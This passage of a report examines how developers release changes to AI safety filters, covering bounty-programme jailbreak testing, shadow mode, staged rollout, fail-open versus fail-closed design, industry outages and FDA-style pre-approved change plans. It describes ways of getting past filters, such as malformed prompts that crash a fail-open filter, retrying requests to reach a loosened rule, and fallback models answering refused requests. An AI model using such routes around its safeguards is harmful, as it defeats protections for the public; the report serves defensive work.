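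Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours to break the system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No method got answers to all eight at that level. Testers had found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the previous version. The newer system's rate is about 40% lower, but if the two were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about half the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the newer system is harder to break. The newer system also cost about an eighth as much to run.

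Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the older version either. Experts outside the programme did find such methods, using automated tools and substantial effort.

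## Staged release and rollback

Some faults appear only when a rule meets live traffic, so developers release many rules in stages. They run the new rule in shadow mode, without enforcing it, then enforce it on a small share of traffic and widen the share while measurements stay within limits. If something goes wrong, they return to the previous version. For agents that have never had such rules, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend starting with software that only records what the agents do, then enforcing rules for well-understood actions first and leaving ambiguous actions to human reviewers.

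Pal and colleagues keep a separate set of lists for each of Uber's agents, so they can update one agent's rules without changing the others. But all agents share one blocklist of known attacks, so a bad entry there could disrupt every agent at once unless Uber releases those entries in stages too.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new rule runs while the old one stays in force, so a developer can watch the new rule for weeks without affecting users. Anthropic ran its newer weapons filter this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the filter missed. The paid testers provided evidence about missed attacks.

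Live traffic contains patterns that test writers don't think of. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's work for fabricated content, partly by flagging repetitive text. On its first production run, in shadow mode, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. An enforced version would have raised the same false alarm every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and it then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. By the rule of three, 26 quiet days are compatible with a false alarm on about one day in nine. They also don't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication, because there may not have been any during that period.

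*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much shadow mode can add to earlier tests. In its experiments on updating robots' skills, tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the faults caught before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Instability when a robot retried a task never showed up in the isolated tests, because it depended on live timing. The split would probably differ for a text filter, which is less sensitive to timing.

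Shadow mode mainly produces a list of requests on which the old and new rules disagree. If the new rule would block 400 requests that the old one allowed, those could be attacks that the old rule missed or customer requests that the new rule would wrongly block. Pal and colleagues therefore treat disagreements as examples to investigate, and count them as errors only after someone has judged them. The list omits mistakes that both rules make. A long list may also overwhelm reviewers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that people may start approving cases mechanically when a policy sends them too many low-risk ones.

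Shadow mode cannot show how people react to a block. They may rephrase the request, give up or open a second account, and an agent that loses a tool may look for another way to do the task. Some rules are also awkward to run in shadow mode. To test a new system prompt, the developer has to generate a second answer to each sampled request and stop the shadow copy from sending real emails or deleting real files.

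### Limited enforcement and automatic stops

Limited enforcement does show these reactions, but it also affects real users. The developer picks a first group, sets limits on measurements such as errors, delays and block rates, and decides in advance what to do if a measurement exceeds its limit.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, automates this decision for its software. In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues describe a system that checks the machines running new code against limits that engineers set. For example, a service might have to keep server errors below 0.1% of responses. Depending on the measurements, the system continues the release, pauses it or restores the old version, and it can act before anyone knows which service is at fault. Engineers also replay data from past incidents to see how quickly the system would have reacted.

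Such limits work well for detecting crashes. A filter that lets too much through is harder to notice, because it causes no errors and fewer complaints. The developer therefore needs a lower limit on how much the filter blocks as well as an upper one, and should keep sending known attacks to the new version to check that it still stops them.

A small stage quickly exposes a large rise in false blocks, but it can miss a small rise or a change that lets harmful requests through. At the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a 1% stage handles about 4,200 requests an hour. If a bad rule blocks 5% of them, the developer will see about 200 blocks an hour instead of the usual four, and can stop the release within minutes. If the rule only doubles the false-block rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the hourly number rises from about four to about eight, which could easily be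 chance. The stage receives an average of one harmful request a day, so the developer would almost certainly not notice if the new rule allowed harmful requests that the old one blocked.

When a developer loosens a rule in stages, assigning the loosened rule by account is safer than assigning it by request, provided that attackers cannot easily open more accounts. If the rule applies to a random 1% of requests, an attacker who sends the same request 400 times has a 98% chance of reaching it at least once.

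### Cisco's two routes

Cisco's release system, described by Swanda and colleagues in 2025, never edits a guardrail that customers are using. Each version is unchangeable, and engineers install the next one beside it. Several versions can run at once, typically one in production and one in shadow, so Cisco can roll back instantly. Because the components never change, Cisco can also store and reuse their scores, so testing a new combination on a large set of prompts is quick and takes little computation.

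New signatures pass through three environments. They first enter the internal database for the comparison on stored prompts. Cisco then runs the complete guardrail with the new signatures on a large collection of prompts in a staging environment. Finally, customers receive the signatures gradually in production. Cisco can add a period in shadow mode if it wants further checks.

A retrained detector takes days to weeks to release. Cisco first runs it alongside the current version in a pre-production environment, using a curated set of prompts. The threat intelligence team and the detector's owners review the differences in results, and engineers update the signatures to correct systematic mistakes. The new detector then runs in shadow mode in production. Before moving customers over, Cisco checks how the false-block rate, the share of attacks caught and the overall flag rate have changed.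 Shadow testing is less informative when Cisco cannot use customers' actual prompts and has to rely on synthetic or previously captured ones.

Signatures get the faster route because their effects are more predictable than those of retraining. This reasoning is sound for what a signature flags, but a new signature can also break the software that reads it.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike also had two release routes. Its Falcon software runs deep inside customers' Windows computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the software were tested extensively, then released to the company's own staff and early adopters before general release. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. On the second route, an automated validator checked detection content, the patterns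 the software looks for. CrowdStrike then released it without stages and gave customers less control over when it arrived.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two pieces of detection content, and one of them crashed Windows. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for this type of content, which defined 21 fields, and the software, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm at first, because all earlier content had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the software never looked for a 21st one. One of the July pieces had a real pattern in that field, which made the software read past the end of its list and crash the computer.

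Several checks missed the fault. The validator also assumed there would be 21 values, so it approved the content. The template's automated tests used the wildcard. The template had passed a stress test in March, and four earlier pieces of content had worked. CrowdStrike relied on this record and did not test the July content in the software that would read it.

Swanda and colleagues list CrowdStrike among the vendors whose false positives broke customers' systems, but the July failure was a crash. The pattern's matches may have been perfectly predictable, and comparing old and new detections would have missed the problem if the comparison used separate matching software. Cisco's second environment would probably have revealed the problem if staging ran the same software as production. Releasing to a few computers first would probably have revealed it too, because a routine message between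 programs was enough to trigger the crash.

CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new piece of content and releasing it to successively larger groups, with a waiting period at each step. Customers can now choose when and where to receive it.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detector is more like a trained safety classifier. A machine-learning model scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot, using a list of traits in a data file. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network at once, because attackers change tactics quickly. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the new version exceeded the limit of 200 and crashed the software that handles customers' web traffic.

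Nobody had edited a rule, so a process that reviewed only rule edits would not have caught the change. Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but the file it corrupted still went to the whole network. The gradual introduction also made the fault harder to diagnose, because each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff at first suspected an attack. Restoring an old file worked, but the team did not focus on doing so until 13:37, more than two hours after errors began at 11:28. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30. A developer that gradually releases only its own edits could have the same failure if its filters also load automatically generated data.

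Cloudflare then changed how it releases configuration, finishing the work in spring 2026. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes Snapstone, a tool that packages a configuration change, releases it progressively, monitors the network's health and automatically reverts the change if needed. It can handle anything from a data file to a single on/off switch. On the platform that runs customers' own programs, updates go to free customers first and reach the most critical groups more slowly. Cloudflare started that process more than 50 times in one week, so gradual releases can still be frequent.

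Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, though it says that only "most" internal configuration changes are now gradual. Still, Cloudflare has as much reason as any AI developer to want instant updates, and it concluded that they are "rarely necessary".

Free customers are a sensible first group when the main risk is an outage. They are a worse choice for a loosened safety filter, because free accounts are the easiest for an attacker to get.

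### How much exposure staging prevents

To compare faults of different sizes, multiply the share of traffic affected by the duration:

exposure = share of traffic × duration

| Fault | Share of traffic | Duration | Equivalent at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer stops it in the first stage | 1% | 60 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Developer stops it in a wider stage | 10% | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
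| Developer releases it globally | 100% | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

The global fault causes about 40 times as much exposure as the first-stage fault, even though engineers fix it in less than half the time. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage affected about 28% of its traffic for about 25 minutes, which is the same exposure as affecting all its traffic for about seven minutes.

Staging also has a cost, because users outside the current stage go without the new protection. Suppose a developer enforces a rule on 1% of traffic for an hour, 10% for the next hour and 50% for a third, and then on everything. Compared with an immediate release, this leaves traffic unprotected for the equivalent of

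60 × (0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 143 minutes

Suppose also that one rule in 100 has a fault that would cause the 25-minute global outage, and that staging always limits the outage to 0.6 minutes. Staging then saves an average of about 0.24 minutes of outage per release. It is worthwhile if a minute of outage is at least 600 times as bad as a minute without the new rule. That is plausible for a routine blocklist entry that might stop one harmful request a month, but it may not be for a rule that blocks a dangerous jailbreak attackers are already using.

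As developers get faster at writing fixes, release checks can account for more of the delay. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the security company Sangfor could once update its guardrail against at most three or four new threats a month. With an automated update system, the company dealt with 14 of 15 threats between April and June 2026. The pace now depends on how quickly threats are found and fixes pass release review. These threats had already got past the guardrail on live traffic, so customers remained exposed during review.

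### When a filter stops working

Developers also have to decide what happens when a filter crashes or cannot load an update. A system that *fails open* lets requests through unchecked, while one that *fails closed* stops them. A third option is to keep using the last good version of the rules, which Cloudflare calls *failing stale*.

Cloudflare now keeps the last good configuration where it can, and otherwise decides whether each service should fail open or closed. Its bot detector would fail open, because an hour of extra bots does less harm to most websites than an hour offline. But the default needs care. During the November outage, Cloudflare's older software kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Many customers didn't use the score and noticed nothing, but those who used it to block bots turned away many legitimate visitors.

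PayPal made different choices for the gateway its staff and products use to reach AI models. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, explain that access control and data protection fail closed. For example, the gateway does not send a prompt if it cannot complete a required check for personal data. Usage monitoring fails open, so a fault in the metrics does not interrupt work. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps the last good policy. New spending limits start in shadow mode because a badly written limit could otherwise cut off the whole company.

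Failing open is much more dangerous for a filter against catastrophic misuse than for a web firewall, because the provider cannot take back an answer. Attackers may also be able to cause the failure. If a malformed prompt crashes a filter that fails open, the prompt works as a jailbreak.

Failing closed is expensive, however. If the hypothetical service's filter normally catches 90% of harmful requests, an hour of failing open lets through about four more, while an hour of failing closed blocks more than 400,000 harmless requests. If each blocked harmless request costs a dollar, failing closed is worthwhile only if the average harmful request does more than about $111,000 of damage, equivalent to a one-in-90,000 chance of causing a $10 billion attack. The threshold would be lower if attackers noticed the outage and sent more requests.

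The provider can reduce this cost by sending requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with requests that its filters block. If the weaker answers cost users five cents each instead of a dollar, the threshold falls to about $5,500. A two-stage filter could also reduce the cost. In the one that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. If the classifier failed, Anthropic could block only those requests.

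Keeping the last good version of the rules running avoids most of these drawbacks, but it can hide a failed update. If a patch for a jailbreak fails to load, the system keeps using the vulnerable filter and looks healthy. PayPal's management software therefore distinguishes the version an administrator has saved from the version in use.

### What rollback cannot undo

Withdrawing the faulty CrowdStrike update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. The number of Windows machines online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July, ten days later.

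Cloudflare had a similar problem in February 2026, while automating a risky manual process as part of its reforms. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a clean-up task that should have removed only the internet address ranges that customers had asked Cloudflare to delete. A faulty query made it start deleting all ranges. The task ran gradually, so an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of the total, had gone offline. For about 300 of these, the servers had also lost the settings needed to bring them back, and the last ones returned more than four hours after the task stopped. The system Cloudflare was building to restore earlier snapshots quickly was not yet in use.

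Rolling back a rule change in an AI system may not undo the damage it caused. If a new permission lets an agent delete files or send emails, withdrawing it does not restore the files or recall the emails. If a faulty filter causes automatic account bans, the bans remain until someone lifts them. An agent with memory may keep using notes it wrote under the faulty rule.

To repair the damage from a faulty version, developers need to know which requests it handled. Uber records the policy version and the decision for every interaction, which would help its staff find the affected users. For permissions that allow irreversible actions, developers should rely less on rollback and test changes longer in shadow mode, which records what the agent would have done but doesn't let it act.

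## Changes approved in advance

Staged release limits the damage from a bad rule change, but the change still needs approval first. A developer that adds several signatures a week can save work by approving that type of change once. Each new signature is then a pre-authorised change, which engineers may release without further approval if it meets conditions reviewers set beforehand.

### What reviewers approve

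Reviewers who approve a single signature can read it and look at its test results, but when they approve a type of change, none of the signatures exists yet. They must decide whether they would accept any signature that fits the description and passes the tests, including a careless one. They therefore review the limits on what engineers may change, the method for testing changes, and the conditions that end the permission. Later, an engineer only has to show that a particular change fits the approved type.

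Advance approval works only if its terms leave no room for judgment about which changes fit. If it covers "minor updates to the filter", the engineer who wants the change decides what is minor. Approving only a change that "adds one signature and edits nothing else" avoids this problem, because anyone can check whether a change fits that description. Reviewers also have to set the pass marks before anyone sees the test results.

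Organisations often pay little attention to pre-authorised changes after making them. Under the IRS policy, staff record and validate every change, but they must hold a formal review only if it failed, caused an incident, or counted as major or an emergency. A pre-authorised change that seems to work may therefore never be examined again. That is reasonable for a routine server update, whose failures are usually obvious, but less so for a safety filter, whose false allows are much harder to notice.

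### The FDA's change plans

US medical device regulation has the most developed version of this idea. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the plan need no further application. The FDA's current advice on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. Although the advice is not binding, a manufacturer must follow its authorised plan and may be selling the device illegally if it departs from it.

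A plan has three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on more data or accepting images from more types of camera. It also covers how often changes will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether they will be the same at every hospital. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update. In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative impact.

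A plan cannot change what the device is for, and generally cannot change the conditions or patients for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific, testable changes intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer usually needs a new application to alter the plan, so it generally cannot use the plan to loosen the plan's limits.

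Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, which require a new application for a significant change. If a planned change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. The 2024 version allows a retest if an investigation shows that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment. A developer that adopts this rule should limit the number of retests, because a bad version may eventually pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly.

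One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model causes significantly fewer false alarms and stays within the margin, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases it. In another, the retrained model is no better at its original task but can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would like to advertise this, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs to submit a new application.

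A developer could write much the same plan for a safety classifier, with false blocks in place of false alarms and the share of attacks caught in place of sensitivity. The FDA's approach suggests that people can approve retraining in advance without being able to predict exactly what it will do, if the tests are good enough. But attackers, unlike patients, look for whatever the tests missed, so such a plan would control false blocks better than false allows.

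### How many plans exist, and how one has worked

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) it identified as authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024, and Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* found them for 30 of 295 devices cleared in 2025. Those two counts total 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have counted differently. The most recent count, Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations.

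*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues consider the low use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One barrier may be the work involved. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) warns that these plans take more work at the start than an ordinary application. A manufacturer that updates its device every two years may never save enough work later to make up for this, but a developer that edits a filter every week probably would.

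One published update gives some evidence of whether plans keep devices safe, which the counts do not measure. Fibresolve is software that checks chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, Imvaria, describe the second version, which the company developed under a plan. This large update added a second neural network, which uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan.

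The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 who had the disease, and version 2 detected 37. Of the 217 who did not have it, version 1 was right about 188 and version 2 about 191. These gains could easily be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement.

It did require two protections against a worse version. First, version 2's sensitivity could not be more than ten percentage points below version 1's, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. That uncertainty was about five points either way, so a version that scored nearly five points lower could have passed. Second, sensitivity had to be significantly above 30%. This fixed minimum was stricter in practice, because a version that detected 32 of the 83 patients, only two fewer than version 1, would have failed it at the usual 5% level.

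Imvaria cannot keep testing on the same patients indefinitely. If it tried ten more designs on these 300 patients and released the one with the best results, those results would be partly due to luck. In its 2024 version, the FDA therefore asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this.

### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a much shorter provision, in paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial conformity assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the provision, adds that the assessment must have covered the change, and describes continued learning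 as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

Read literally, the provision covers only systems that change themselves. It would not cover a filter that engineers edit by hand or a classifier that a developer retrains separately and then installs. For those, a provider would have to rely on Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes from its definition of a substantial modification. Self-changing systems may also be rare among high-risk products. Morgan Lewis reports that the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA had authorised by mid-2025 all used locked algorithms.

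Article 43(4) itself sets no test method, no limit on the number of changes and no expiry date. The protection it gives will depend on how narrowly providers describe their planned changes and how closely anyone checks those descriptions.

### An illustrative plan for a safety filter

The following invented plan is for the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day, whose filter wrongly blocks about 10,000 of them. It lets engineers add signatures for newly discovered attacks without getting approval for each one.

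| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add one signature that refuses matching requests and does nothing else |
| Test for false blocks | No matches among 300,000 harmless requests, sampled afresh from the past month |
| Other tests | The signature stops the attack it targets, blocks nothing in a fixed set of urgent medical and crisis requests, and runs without errors in a full copy of the production system |
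| Release | 1% of traffic for an hour, 10% for another hour, then all traffic |
| Cap on added false blocks | 1,000 a day for all the new signatures together, and 0.5% of harmless requests on any one subject |
| Stopping conditions | Engineers withdraw any signature that causes more than 100 false blocks a day; the plan is suspended if the total exceeds the cap or engineers have to withdraw two signatures |
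| Maximum number of changes | 20, followed by a fresh review |
| Expiry | Permission to add signatures ends after 90 days; existing signatures stay in force |
| Exclusions | Disabling, deleting or narrowing an older rule; adding an exception; changing a threshold; retraining a classifier; using a kind of pattern the filter has not run before |

By the rule of three, a signature that matches none of 300,000 independent harmless requests probably causes fewer than about 100 false blocks a day. Even a signature that would wrongly block only ten requests a day has a 26% chance of matching at least one request in the sample and failing the test. Engineers can still propose a failed signature as a normal change, which takes longer.

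Twenty signatures that each caused 100 false blocks a day would cause 2,000 in total, twice the cap, so the developer has to measure the total, for example by having people judge a daily sample of the blocked requests. The developer also needs the limit for each subject. A thousand false blocks are 0.01% of all traffic, but if they all fell on a subject with 20,000 requests a day, such as school chemistry, the filter would wrongly block 5% of those requests.

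The signatures trigger a refusal instead of rerouting the request to a fallback model, because rerouting could make the system less safe. Anthropic found with Fable 5.1 that a fallback model may answer a request the main model would have refused. A refusal is worse for the user than a weaker answer, which is another reason for a tight cap.

Withdrawing a signature lets through the attack it was blocking. The stopping conditions allow this for an attack that produces scam emails, since 100 false blocks a day may well do more harm. For an attack that extracts instructions for a biological weapon, the plan should instead require engineers to call a reviewer and leave the signature in place until the reviewer decides.

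For a similar reason, the expiry date applies to the permission, not the signatures. If each signature expired after 90 days, the filter would become looser without anyone approving it. Old signatures do need checking, since some will block harmless requests long after attackers have changed methods, but removing them should be a normal change.

### Cloudflare's outage of December 2025

Following an established procedure does not make a change safe if nobody has used the procedure on that kind of change. On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare was trying to protect customers against a critical flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites use. Its firewall could inspect only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, so engineers began raising the limit to one megabyte, releasing the change gradually. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size, and the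 engineers decided to turn it off because it did not affect customers' traffic.

Cloudflare staff used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a malfunctioning rule. The company had used it several times before, and staff followed the standard procedure for it. But the killswitch relied on a system that sent changes to the whole network within seconds.

A typical firewall rule blocks, logs or skips a request. The test tool depended on a rule with a different action, "execute", which runs another set of rules. Cloudflare had never used the killswitch on such a rule. The software skipped the rule as intended, but then tried to read results that the rule had not produced, and failed. The bug had gone unnoticed for many years.

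The change went out at 08:47 UTC and took full effect a minute later. After automated alerts, staff declared an incident at 08:50 and restored all traffic by 09:12. For about 25 minutes, websites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its managed firewall rules returned errors for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

The killswitch's earlier successes were good evidence that it worked on the kinds of rule staff had used it on, but staff had never used it on an "execute" rule. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake when it relied on earlier content that all had a wildcard in the crucial field. A pre-authorised procedure should therefore cover only kinds of change that have already been tested or made successfully, and the first use on a new kind should be a normal change. Reviewers might not have found Cloudflare's bug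 by reading the code, but they could have tried the killswitch on one server. Cloudflare could also have tested it on each type of action before approving the procedure for general use.

This limit helps only if people recognise which differences matter. Before the outage, a rule's action may have seemed no more important than its name or age, and no plan can list every way a new change might differ from earlier ones. Even changes that fit the plan therefore need to be released in stages. Cloudflare needed a fast killswitch for rules that were doing harm, but the test tool was harmless, so staff could have disabled it gradually. After its November outage, the company had promised to release such changes gradually, but it had not finished the work.

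Under the invented filter plan, this change would have needed individual review, because the plan does not give advance approval to changes that disable rules. An engineer might still have argued that this exclusion was not meant for a test rule that never touched customers' requests. Exclusions work best when they also cover changes that seem harmless, because the people at Cloudflare had good reason to think their change was harmless.

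### Many small changes

Even if every change fits its plan, the changes can add up to one that reviewers would have rejected. Suppose a plan lets a developer release a retrained classifier if its detection rate is at most two percentage points below that of the version it is compared with. The classifier caught 90% of attacks at launch, and each update lowers that rate by 1.5 points.

| Version | Attacks caught | Change from previous version | Change from launch |
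|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 90.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 88.5% | −1.5 points, passes | −1.5 points, passes |
| Update 2 | 87.0% | −1.5 points, passes | −3.0 points, fails |
| Update 3 | 85.5% | −1.5 points, passes | −4.5 points, fails |
| Update 4 | 84.0% | −1.5 points, passes | −6.0 points, fails |

If the developer compares each update only with the previous one, all four pass, and the classifier ends up missing 60% more attacks than it did at launch. Comparing each update with the launch version stops the decline at the second update.

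However, the launch version is a poor standard once the classifier has improved. If an update raised the catch rate to 96%, a later one could lower it to 88.5% and still pass the comparison with launch, although users would lose 7.5 percentage points of protection. The FDA's 2024 version recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the most recent version, which would detect a decline from either. The fixed minimum in Fibresolve's plan also limits decline, because it stays the same however many updates Imvaria makes. The published results cover only one update, so they cannot show how well these protections work over a long series.

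A developer can compare a later version of its rules with the launch version only if it can still run the launch version. Old signatures are easy to run, but running an old probe also requires the model it was built for. Because test requests go out of date, the developer should run both versions on recent attacks and recent ordinary traffic as well as on the original tests.

Cumulative limits, such as the cap of 1,000 false blocks a day, stop a series of changes when its total effect gets too large, without requiring each change to be compared with anything. They also discourage engineers from splitting a big change into small ones. An engineer who wanted to block a whole subject might write 20 narrow signatures that each passed, but together they would soon exceed the limit for that subject.

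Both protections can fail when reviewers renew the plan. If each 90-day plan allows 1,000 more false blocks a day and each renewal resets the count to zero, the filter could be causing about 4,000 more a day after a year, an increase of 40%. Ordinary record-keeping does not prevent this. The IRS, for example, requires staff to update its configuration baselines, the approved descriptions of its systems, to reflect each change. A baseline updated this way includes the drift, so the developer has to keep the launch version separately.

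The FDA lets the starting point move only when it makes a new decision. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version before any changes under the plan. They can use the updated version only once the FDA has cleared it in a later application. In that application, the FDA does not intend to re-examine each change, but it expects a summary of the changes and needs to understand how the device now performs. Reviewers renewing a filter plan could likewise avoid re-examining 20 old signatures, but they should see the total change since launch and decide whether to accept the result as the new starting point.

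## Emergency changes

Reviewers can approve a type of change in advance only if they can describe it, and attackers often find a method that no plan covers. Engineers may then have to release a fix before anyone can finish the usual review. Such a change is an emergency because the harm grows with delay. If attackers are using a jailbreak to write working exploits, more people are harmed every hour. Loosening a rule can also be an emergency, such as when a faulty filter is blocking people who ask what to do about an overdose.

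Commercial losses also grow with delay, but a late launch leaves the public no worse off than before. A rival's release, a promised launch date or an impatient customer is therefore a reason to work faster on a normal change, not to skip its checks. Outages are harder to classify because customers lose work while the developer loses money. Staff can ask whether they would still skip the check if no revenue were at stake.

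### What can wait

A developer can usually postpone the two slowest steps, broad evaluation and committee approval. A broad evaluation may take days, and much of it covers behaviour that a filter edit is unlikely to affect. A committee takes time to assemble, and if the change is easy to reverse, its members can still reject it the next day. The other safeguards take little time and matter more when people are hurrying.

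| Safeguard to keep | Reason |
|---|---|
| A second person | A colleague can spot a tired engineer's slip, and nobody can switch off a filter alone |
| A short test | It finds crashes and rules that block far too much |
| A record | Staff need it to find the affected requests and to explain the change later |
| A way back | It limits how long a fault lasts |
| An expiry date | It forces somebody to decide whether the change should stay |
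| A later review | It covers the checks that the developer postponed |

Each change made during an emergency has to qualify as an emergency change on its own. The change that caused Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 came up during urgent work on the React flaw, but it only turned off an internal test tool and could have waited. Afterwards, Cloudflare froze all changes to its network until it had better ways to contain and reverse them.

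### An illustrative decision rule

Running a check before release delays the fix, but it may stop a faulty fix from reaching users. One way to weigh the two is to skip the check if

h × t > p × d × C

Here h is the harm per hour that the fix would prevent, and t is the number of hours the check takes. p is the chance that the fix has a serious fault, d is the chance that the check would find the fault, and C is the harm from releasing a faulty fix. Both harms must be in the same units. Suppose h is 2, p is 5% and C is 500.

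| Check | Cost of waiting | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, finds 80% of faults | 2 × 24 = 48 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20 | Skip before release |
| One hour, finds 60% of faults | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.05 × 0.6 × 500 = 15 | Keep |

The developer should therefore run the one-hour check, release the fix, and run the 24-hour check while the fix is live. After the short check, there is less reason to wait another day than the table suggests. If the long check would find everything the short one does, it would add only another 20% of the faults. Catching those before release would avoid an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 500 = 5, but the delay would cause a loss of 48.

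C depends on how soon staff would notice a fault and whether they could undo it. A way to reverse the change and a brief first stage of release both lower C, so it is safer to postpone the long check. C might be much higher for a fix that could do irreversible damage. If it were above 1,200, the 24-hour check would be worth the wait even at this rate of harm. The developer may also be able to stop the harm by taking the affected feature offline. In that case h is only the harm from doing without the feature, which may leave plenty of time for testing.

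The rule is only as reliable as its estimates, which people make under pressure. In the example, the 24-hour check becomes worthwhile if h is below 0.83 instead of 2, or if the chance of a fault is above 12% instead of 5%. An engineer could easily misjudge either figure by that much at two in the morning, and a rushed fix is probably more likely to be faulty than a routine one. The one-hour check is a much safer choice because it stays worthwhile until h exceeds 15.

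Many of the people who could estimate these numbers have a reason to skew them. The engineer who wrote the fix will tend to believe it works. A researcher who reports a jailbreak for a bounty gains if it looks serious, and a company whose product is offline gains if it looks trivial. A developer can estimate p, d and C in advance from its records of past changes, so staff only have to estimate h during the emergency. Someone who neither wrote the fix nor answers for the product's revenue should make that estimate, preferably as a range. If h could be anything from 0.5 to 8, the one-hour check is worthwhile across the whole range, but the 24-hour check only at the low end. A temporary restriction, such as sending the affected requests to a weaker model, could then give staff time to find out more.

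### Whether fast filter updates work

Releasing a hurried fix makes sense only if it is likely to stop the attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response*, on models that are now old. They gave each defence a few successful examples of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per type to imitate those examples for other harmful requests, and the researchers used the results to update the defence.

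The researchers compared five kinds of update: writing fixed text patterns much like signatures, retraining the classifier that screens requests, training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the text, showing the screening classifier similar attacks as examples, and adding protective wording to each user's prompt. They averaged the results over three guarded models: GPT-4o and two smaller ones from Meta and Mistral.

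Retraining the screening classifier worked best. After the defence had seen one example of each attack type, the success rate of further attacks fell more than 240-fold for those types and more than 15-fold for unseen variants. Text patterns also cut the success rate of the types they had seen more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. A text pattern may therefore be a good stopgap while a classifier is being retrained, but attackers can probably get around it sooner than a retrained classifier.

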